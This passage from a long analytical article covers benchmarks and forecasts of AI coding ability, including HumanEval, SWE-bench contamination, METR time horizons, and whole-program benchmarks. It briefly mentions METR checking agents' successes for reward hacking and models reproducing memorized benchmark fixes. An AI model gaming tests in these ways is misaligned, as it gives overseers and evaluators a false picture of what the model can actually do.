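pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. A model with 20 correct attempts out of 200 has a pass@1 of 10 percent and a pass@10 of about 66 percent.

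GPT-3 solved none of the problems. Codex solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt, and the version with extra fine-tuning solved 77.5 percent when it made 100 attempts at each problem and the researchers used the tests to pick a correct one. Users usually have no such tests. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5 percent.

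*Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports a first-attempt score of 67.8 percent on HumanEval for a version of Code Llama, a model anyone could download. But HumanEval's problems take only a few lines to solve, and some wrong programs pass its tests. When AlphaCode's developers checked 50 passing programs from their rival system by hand, 30 percent were incorrect.

### AlphaCode in programming contests

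Contest problems are harder because their descriptions do not include a method for solving them. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) entered their system in simulations of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. The final tests were hidden, and all the training data was older than the problems.

AlphaCode learned first from 715 gigabytes of GitHub code and then from about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem it generated many programs, sometimes a million or more, half in Python and half in C++. It ran them on the examples in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99 percent that failed. It then ran the rest on extra inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs, since correct programs tend to match while wrong ones fail in different ways. Finally,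 it submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to a total of ten.

On average, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3 percent, slightly below the middle. It was the first computer system to reach that level, but it made an enormous number of attempts, and for about a tenth of the problems none passed even the published examples. Three years later, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's models nearly matched the best human contestants. The improvement came from more reinforcement learning and from letting the models reason longer before answering.

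### SWE-bench and real projects

Programming contestants start with an empty file, while most professional programmers change existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It included only cases where a programmer had fixed the problem and added at least one test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. That left 2,294 tasks out of about 90,000 proposed changes. A model's changes had to pass those tests without breaking others that checked existing functions.

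The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changed about 33 of them. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. This was partly because the models were not agents and could not search the project or run anything. Instead, a simple keyword search chose some files, and the model wrote its fix in one go. At the setting where Claude 2 did best, the search found any of the files that needed changing in only about 35 percent of cases. But when the researchers supplied exactly those files, Claude 2 still solved only 4.8 percent of the tasks.

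In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers selected 500 tasks with clearer descriptions and fairer tests to form SWE-bench Verified. The top score had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it. That score is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.96 percent, because the tasks were different and the newer models worked as agents, but the difference is too large for these changes to explain most of it.

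OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. The first is that many of the remaining failures were caused by faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task. Other tests checked for features that the task didn't specify. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16 percent of the full set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, and the top score was already close to that.

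The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers. The tests were held out, but the projects and their fixes were public. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce fixes or details of particular tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In its reasoning on one task, it mentioned an option that the developers only added in a later version of the program.

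It is unclear how much of the 80.9 percent came from memorized answers. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. Newer comparisons show that skill at software engineering is partly separate from other abilities. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-6 Astra led all models in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering benchmarks.

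SWE-bench mostly covers maintenance work where feedback is easy to get. Its tasks come from well-maintained projects, and each had an outcome clear enough for somebody to write a test. A high score is good evidence that a model can fix bugs of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can decide what a program should do or keep its design in order for years.

### Brittleness in the model and in its programs

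Kurzweil argued in 2001 that learned systems could become complex without being brittle. Codex fit this in one respect, since it almost always produced something, even if the request was vague or badly spelled. But its success could drop sharply after small changes to a request. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks from 13 simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and found that each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, going from two steps to six would cut the rate almost 40-fold, whereas a human programmer who can combine two such steps can usually combine six.

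Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the user's code contained subtle bugs, even if the user told it to write correct code. The gap between what it wrote and what it could write was wider for larger models. A model that predicts what comes next tends to continue bad code with more bad code.

These results are for an early model. Later models can do much longer tasks, but they still had trouble with unfamiliar code in 2025. Alex Gu told MIT that every company's code is somewhat different, and that models trained on public code may break a private project's internal rules or call functions that do not exist in it.

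Codex's failures differ from the ones Lanier described. In one example, Chen and colleagues asked it to take four numbers, add 3 to one, subtract 4 from two others, and return the product of all four. The program it wrote left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. It runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a crash.

An agent can run its code, read the error and try again, as human programmers do, so it does not have to be right the first time. The jump from 37.7 to 77.5 percent on HumanEval shows how much a program can gain from many attempts and a reliable way to choose among them. An agent can do better still, because the error message may tell it what to change. Repeated attempts are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given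 ability to about a third each year.

The benefit of generating many programs and keeping those that pass a set of tests depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 5 percent of a model's attempts are correct, 10 percent are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. Only a third of the passing programs are then correct, and making more attempts doesn't change that share. If better tests reduce the wrong programs that pass from 10 percent of all attempts to 0.5 percent, ten out of eleven passing programs are correct. Li and colleagues improved their tests in this way by adding generated ones to their contest problems. Among the solved problems they checked by hand, the share with an incorrect program that had passed fell from 62 to 4 percent.

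Retrying makes the agent more reliable, but the program it delivers is still ordinary, exact software. An agent may understand a patient's date of birth in any format, but if the booking program it wrote accepts only one, the program will reject or misread the others. The clinic could have the agent repair the program if a person or monitoring software notices the mistake.

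## How fast AI's reach in software tasks has grown, 2025 to 2026

Once models solve most of the tasks in a benchmark such as HumanEval or SWE-bench Verified, their scores can hardly rise further, and a 20-point rise doesn't show how much harder the newly solved tasks were. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to avoid these problems by expressing difficulty in hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues introduced its measure, the time horizon, in 2025, and much of the argument about when AI will build software alone now concerns how fast the time horizon is growing.

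### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher usually estimates the length.

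Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff check suspicious successes for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. Solving it for t gives the task length at any success rate p:

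length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent success, the expression in brackets is 1/4. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours if β is 1, but only 1 hour if β is 0.5.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

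### From fifty minutes to sixteen hours

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, although such models could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes.

In January 2026, METR switched from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run rate of progress stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

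| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The difference between the two middle columns comes mostly from the tasks, since many of the models are the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, so the estimated growth between them became faster. The 131-day figure has a 95 percent interval from 107 to 161 days. The difference between the rows is harder to attribute to the tasks, because growth is faster in the later periods on both sets.

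Newer models then reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

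METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tests models on new, harder tasks. These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

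Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an indirect estimate that the best models of late 2026 have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, got this figure by converting Anthropic's internal index of AI capability into task lengths. His estimate assumes that the relation between the index and the time horizon holds for tasks longer than those on which METR could check it.

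### Reliability under a constant failure rate

Anyone who plans to use an agent's code without reading it needs a success rate well above 50 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how the two are related in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using a simple assumption. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a mistake it cannot recover from in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If it gets through h hours half the time, it gets through 2h hours a quarter of the time, and in general

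success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

If a model's 50 percent horizon, h, is 16 hours, its success rate stays above 80 percent for tasks of up to 5.2 hours and above 99 percent for tasks of up to 14 minutes. It would complete a project that takes a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, about once in a thousand attempts. To be 99 percent reliable on 16-hour tasks, it would need a 50 percent horizon 69 times as long. That would take about six more doublings, or 2.2 years at one doubling every 131 days.

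METR's figures for the 80 percent horizon can be used to check the assumption. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes 25 minutes for GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and Naam gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR |
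|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 5 h 9 min or more | 4 h |

The constant-rate prediction is too optimistic in every row, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5's record on two-hour tasks looks more like a mix of tasks it can do and tasks it can't than like random failures at a constant rate.

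If the agent's failures were random, a developer with good tests could run it several times and keep a version that passed. Retrying doesn't help on tasks the agent always fails, but the developer can learn which kinds of task those are and give them to someone else. The agent would then be much more reliable on the remaining tasks than its overall horizon suggests.

Predictions of how long a task AI can complete with very high reliability depend almost entirely on the chosen curve. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies 99 percent success on tasks of up to about 4 minutes, while a logistic curve through its 50 and 80 percent horizons implies about 7 seconds. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects 99 percent horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent horizons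 but has not measured this.

Even the 80 percent horizon moves unevenly. It barely changed between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, although the 50 percent horizon doubled. Someone following only the 80 percent figures could have concluded at the end of 2025 that reliability had stalled. By the following spring, the 80 percent horizon had grown about ninefold.

### Uncertain human times and few long tasks

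The writer Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR bases its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The times are noisy. A March 2026 analysis by METR found that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. METR probably overestimates how long most of the longest tasks take, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

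A uniform error in the human times does not affect the growth rate, however. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

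An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, METR's estimates for long tasks would be shorter than the time a typical professional needs, and real progress would be faster than METR reports. If METR instead overestimated the length of long tasks, real progress would be slower than it reports.

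The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the data had only six tasks of two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests, without making it better at ordinary programming. Later results remained sensitive to a few tasks. When METR removed the tasks whose descriptions or solutions were public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem they contain.

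METR's David Rein agreed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The noise is a good reason not to treat the latest point on the chart as a leap or a disappointment, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, which is based on many models over several years.

### What the choice of curve changes

METR's logistic curve assumes that a model almost never fails very short tasks. Models occasionally do, which makes the fitted curve shallower and lengthens the 50 percent horizon. In one test, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. In early 2026, METR also found a mistake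 in its fitting procedure, and correcting it shortened recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

These changes are large, but most are smaller than the intervals METR already publishes. Changing the horizon by a factor of 1.5 is equivalent to about 0.6 of a doubling, so at 131 days per doubling it moves a forecast by less than three months.

A deeper statistical problem is that equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI depart from a straight line. For tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty hardly increased with length, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and later models crossed this easy stretch during the next two years. Some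 of the acceleration since 2023 may therefore come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

The easy stretch cannot explain the growth after February 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above it by then, with a horizon of about an hour. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours a year later, the horizon had doubled about every three months. Even the lower estimate of 7 hours implies a doubling about every four months.

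Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. This weakens claims that AI itself is "improving exponentially", as Lewis says, but it matters less for the practical question of when an agent can do a job of a certain length.

### Clean tasks, messy work and whole projects

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, unlike most paid work. A programmer at the clinic might spend a morning finding out that two receptionists mean different things by "cancelled", and no automatic test would have shown that they needed to ask. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messiest half. In follow-up work by METR, success rates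 dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Using data from AI companies, Naam calculates that AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons predicted from general capability scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from METR's use of outside contractors, but Naam puts that effect at tenfold at most.

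Naam also thinks ability at real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these rates, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the ranges, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, close to METR's trend.

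The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These estimates are weak, because each curve is based on only two points and these lengths lie well outside the ranges, but they agree with Naam's result. On OpenAI's own work, agents seem to have become able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR expects the two horizons to grow together, but that may not hold outside METR's tasks.

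*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR has also tried a measure that is not simply pass or fail, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR compared people and six models at speeding up the training of a small language model, using a public contest in which people had spent very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which human and AI work become equally good value. It ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the models, and the two best models gained about 1 and 1.5 percent.

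Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the company whose product became Google Docs, argues that a software project is more than a set of tasks. Someone has to decide which tasks are worth doing and in what order, and early decisions make later ones easier or harder. Suppose an agent building the clinic's system allows only one doctor per appointment. Every test passes until the clinic introduces joint appointments a year later, and then the code from dozens of correctly completed tasks has to be changed at once.

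METR can answer part of this. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, and its long tasks are supposed to be hard to split up. A typical one is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. But no task in the 2026 set takes more than 30 hours, and none involves negotiating with a client or maintaining the program afterwards, so the set cannot reveal decisions that cause trouble only in the second year. MirrorCode, Epoch AI's benchmark in which agents rebuild entire programs, comes closer to testing a project.

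### How the forecasts turned out

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. In October he said that the 90 percent figure had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. But AI wrote only about half of Google's code that autumn, so the forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. Amodei judged the models' ability fairly well but assumed that other companies would adopt them almost immediately. His forecast was also about lines of code, which are a poor guide to labour saved. If writing code is 30 percent of the work on a project, automating 90 percent of it removes only 27 percent of the total.

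*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had AI become a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Such a system would do everything the best human programmers at an AI company do, but faster and more cheaply. Readers on the forum LessWrong began checking the scenario's predictions in August 2025. One of them noted that the scenario predicted a top score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, but the top score was only 75 percent. This was a poor test of the scenario, because OpenAI's later review of the benchmark implied that flawed tasks limited legitimate scores to about 84 percent.

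Another reader, β-redex, compared GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's fastest curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. They did not see how any model could get there that year. None did, and Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November, about a ninth of the year-end forecast. But Mythos Preview reached 4 hours by April 2026, only a few months behind the curve.

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project revised its model and pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three years, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. The revision soon looked like a mistake. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly with help from AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger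 Zvi Mowshowitz, this pace was several months ahead of the original scenario, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

The project then shortened its forecast again. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it shortened the forecast too much, and puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under half. *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder by March 2027, a date that has not yet passed. So far it has been roughly right about AI accelerating its own development and much less accurate about ordinary work. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold, although its forecasters had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ.

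Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, so her forecast implied a doubling about every 174 days, closer to the long trend than to the recent one. By March, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours. Her assumption that growth would slow towards its older rate had failed within two months. METR's tasks are too short to test her second forecast.

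*metr time horizons now 10x year* made a similar assumption but gave a reason for it. It attributed the fast growth to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, starting from a low level. Once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of their computing, spending on it can grow only as fast as total spending, so the paper expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. Mythos Preview showed no sign of a slowdown in the spring, but the forecast extends through 2027.

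Sceptics who expected a plateau have predicted the trend least accurately. The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay in 2022 titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result, he maintains that the essay was about the limits of scale alone, and attributes much of the recent gain to added tools such as code interpreters and verification. He may be right about how the models improved, but that does not help the case against autonomous software engineering, since a coding agent includes its tools. His stronger arguments are that 50 percent success is a low standard and that software engineers oversee projects lasting months or years.

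### Choosing between a long trend and a short one

METR's first results, from early 2025, gave two trends that can now be put to a small test. Time horizons had doubled every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but about every four months for the most recent models. Starting from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slower rate predicts about 3 hours for February 2026 and the faster rate about 7 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is still above the slower prediction.

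Short trends are usually less trustworthy than long ones because they depend on fewer points and people tend to notice them just after an unusually good result. A short trend deserves more weight if there is an identifiable reason for the change, if it keeps predicting new results, and if it holds when the measurement changes. The faster growth in time horizons meets all three criteria fairly well. It followed the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on code. It predicted Opus 4.6 better than the long trend did, although a single success could be luck. It also appears in both of METR's task sets.

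But the faster growth may not last. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Companies cannot increase spending at the same rate indefinitely, so the short trend is a better guide to the next year than to the next decade, unless AI's own contribution to research replaces the growth in spending.

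The choice has large consequences for the 10,000-hour program that Kurzweil's rate put sixty years away. A 50 percent horizon growing from 16 hours in April 2026 needs 9.3 doublings to reach 10,000 hours:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 5.0 years | Spring 2031 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 3.3 years | Summer 2029 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.3 years | Summer 2028 |

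If the failure rate is constant, reaching 80 percent success would take another 1.6 doublings, or five to eleven more months. All of these dates are much earlier than Kurzweil's rate implied. The gap between his rate and even the slowest AI trend is much larger than the differences among the AI trends.

The dates assume that a 10,000-hour project is just a longer version of a 16-hour task and that the client can specify it as clearly. If the tasks at OpenAI are a better guide, the starting point is about 2 hours rather than 16, which delays the dates by three doublings, or 9 to 18 months. Continued unreliability would delay autonomous engineering by much more than that, because an agent that still makes mistakes in ordinary 15-minute tasks will need someone to find them.

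## Whole programs built by AI, and how well they survive change, 2026

The tasks in METR's early 2026 set take a person at most 30 hours, which is too little time to build most useful programs, let alone maintain them. Several groups therefore had agents build entire programs during 2026. Other groups had agents keep changing programs that the agents had written themselves, and the agents did much worse at this.

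### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, in which agents rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. The programs include compression tools, interpreters (programs that run code written in a particular language) and software for biologists. An agent can run the original on any input and read its documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access. To pass, its version must exactly match the original's output on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, so a single wrong character fails the task. Epoch AI withholds an average of 34 percent of the tests from the agent, so it can't succeed by storing the expected answers.

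Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that would make the model 6 to 49 times as fast, at a cost of $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work replaced. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one on an obscure command for editing dates. Because of that failure, they don't count as solved under MirrorCode's strict rule.

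The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports the benchmark's first full results. Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 percent. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have solved about 30 percent. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest, although one attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90 percent of the tests.

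Epoch AI has since made its leaderboard harder by dropping the small programs. Agents now rebuild each of 15 medium and large programs in two languages, generally Go and Ada (Ada has much less public code to learn from). They get three attempts at each, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Scores on this version can't be compared with the earlier 56 percent.

The original programs are all open-source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on programs with them. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped.

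MirrorCode also doesn't test whether agents can work out what a program's requirements should be, which is one of the hardest parts of the work. A client's request always leaves details open, as Rich and Waters pointed out, but in MirrorCode an agent can settle any of them by running the original program and looking at the output. The benchmark is still strong evidence that agents can design and write programs of this size once the requirements are fixed.

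### Why ProgramBench scores were so much lower

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) set agents a very similar challenge. They had to rebuild 200 programs by running them and reading their documentation, without seeing the source code. At launch, none of the nine models fully rebuilt a single program. Opus 4.7, which led on MirrorCode, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on only 3 percent of the programs.

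The same model did well on MirrorCode and badly on ProgramBench, so the difference must come mostly from the conditions. ProgramBench includes huge programs such as FFmpeg, which processes video, and the database engine SQLite. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* gives the benchmark's limits as a thousand steps and six hours, less than half the time that Opus 4.7 needed for gotree. MirrorCode gives agents a tool that scores their program against the visible tests whenever they like. In ProgramBench, the documentation covers only part of what the tests check, so agents have to discover the rest by experiment, including how the original program handles unusual combinations of options. Four leading agents spent 23 to 34 percent of their actions on such experiments.

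The score of zero lasted less than a week. Lieret announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had completely rebuilt one program at two settings, once in C and once in Python. A more lasting finding, from Yang and colleagues, is that models tend to put all their code in a single file, unlike the people who wrote the original programs. Tests that check only a program's output cannot detect this, but it matters to anyone who has to change the program later.

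Agents can also work on one program in parallel. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, at a cost of about $20,000. Carlini left the code to the agents and worked on the tests and feedback that guided them. The compiler grew to about 100,000 lines and could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for the code that starts Linux on a PC. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix such defects but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs often broke something that had worked.

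### From a short description to a product

Most clients have no existing program to copy. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* instead gives models descriptions of web applications, each less than a page long and in everyday language. One describes a site where people post short messages to their followers. A model has up to five hours to build each application. Another AI then clicks through the site and runs 20 to 60 tests, such as signing up or submitting a form. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 83.5 percent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 80.9 percent and Gemini 4 Neon at 80.2 percent. On average, Fable 5.2 took 41 minutes and cost $22 per application.

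These percentages are the average share of tests passed, not the share of applications that work completely. At 83.5 percent, an application with 40 tests fails six or seven of them, and Vals AI notes that no model consistently passes every test. Since 23 November, a test has counted as passed only if every step in it succeeds; before that, 90 percent was enough. The stricter rule generally lowered scores, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

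The failures are often in the functions that matter most. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) had eight models build copies of well-known business products, including Calendly, which schedules appointments, and Shopify, which runs online shops. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74 percent. Logins and forms for editing records usually worked, but 16 of 24 Calendly copies let two people book the same slot, and 18 offered appointments during the hour that clocks skip in spring. Of the 24 Shopify copies, 22 let two customers both buy the last item in stock.

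A clinic that tested such a booking system with one user at a time would see nothing wrong, but double bookings would start once patients competed for slots. Chauhan and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where the logic worked but people couldn't reach it. GPT-5.5's copy of one product passed about 85 percent of the checks on its underlying logic but only 14 percent of those carried out through the screen.

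These counts include weak models, which makes the problems look more widespread than they are. GPT-5.5 failed 19 percent of the checks on simultaneous requests, time rules and invalid input, while GLM-5.2 failed 73 percent. This gap suggests that such errors depend heavily on the model's skill. But even with the best result, a business would have to test the product carefully and send it back for repairs.

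### Making agents live with their own code

All of these benchmarks stop when the program is finished. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) made agents return to programs they had written earlier. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a description of what it should do. At each later one, it gets a new description and has to extend its own code. It no longer has the earlier conversation, so it must read the code to work out how the program functions.

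In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. At the second checkpoint, the program must also search files in two more languages. The third checkpoint adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. If the agent has scattered details of Python throughout the program, it has to rewrite much of the program at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

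None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, fully passing 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. To fully pass a checkpoint, a program must also pass all the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake that the agent never finds can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent if only the new tests count, and 66.8 percent if only the tests of functions that the description explicitly mentions or shows count. Its programs therefore usually did their main job but often failed on less obvious cases.

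Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. Programmers divide a program into functions, named sections that each do one job. A function's cyclomatic complexity, CC, is the number of independent paths through it, which is roughly one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions it contains. The researchers gave each function f a mass that also depends on SLOC, its number of lines of code:

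mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

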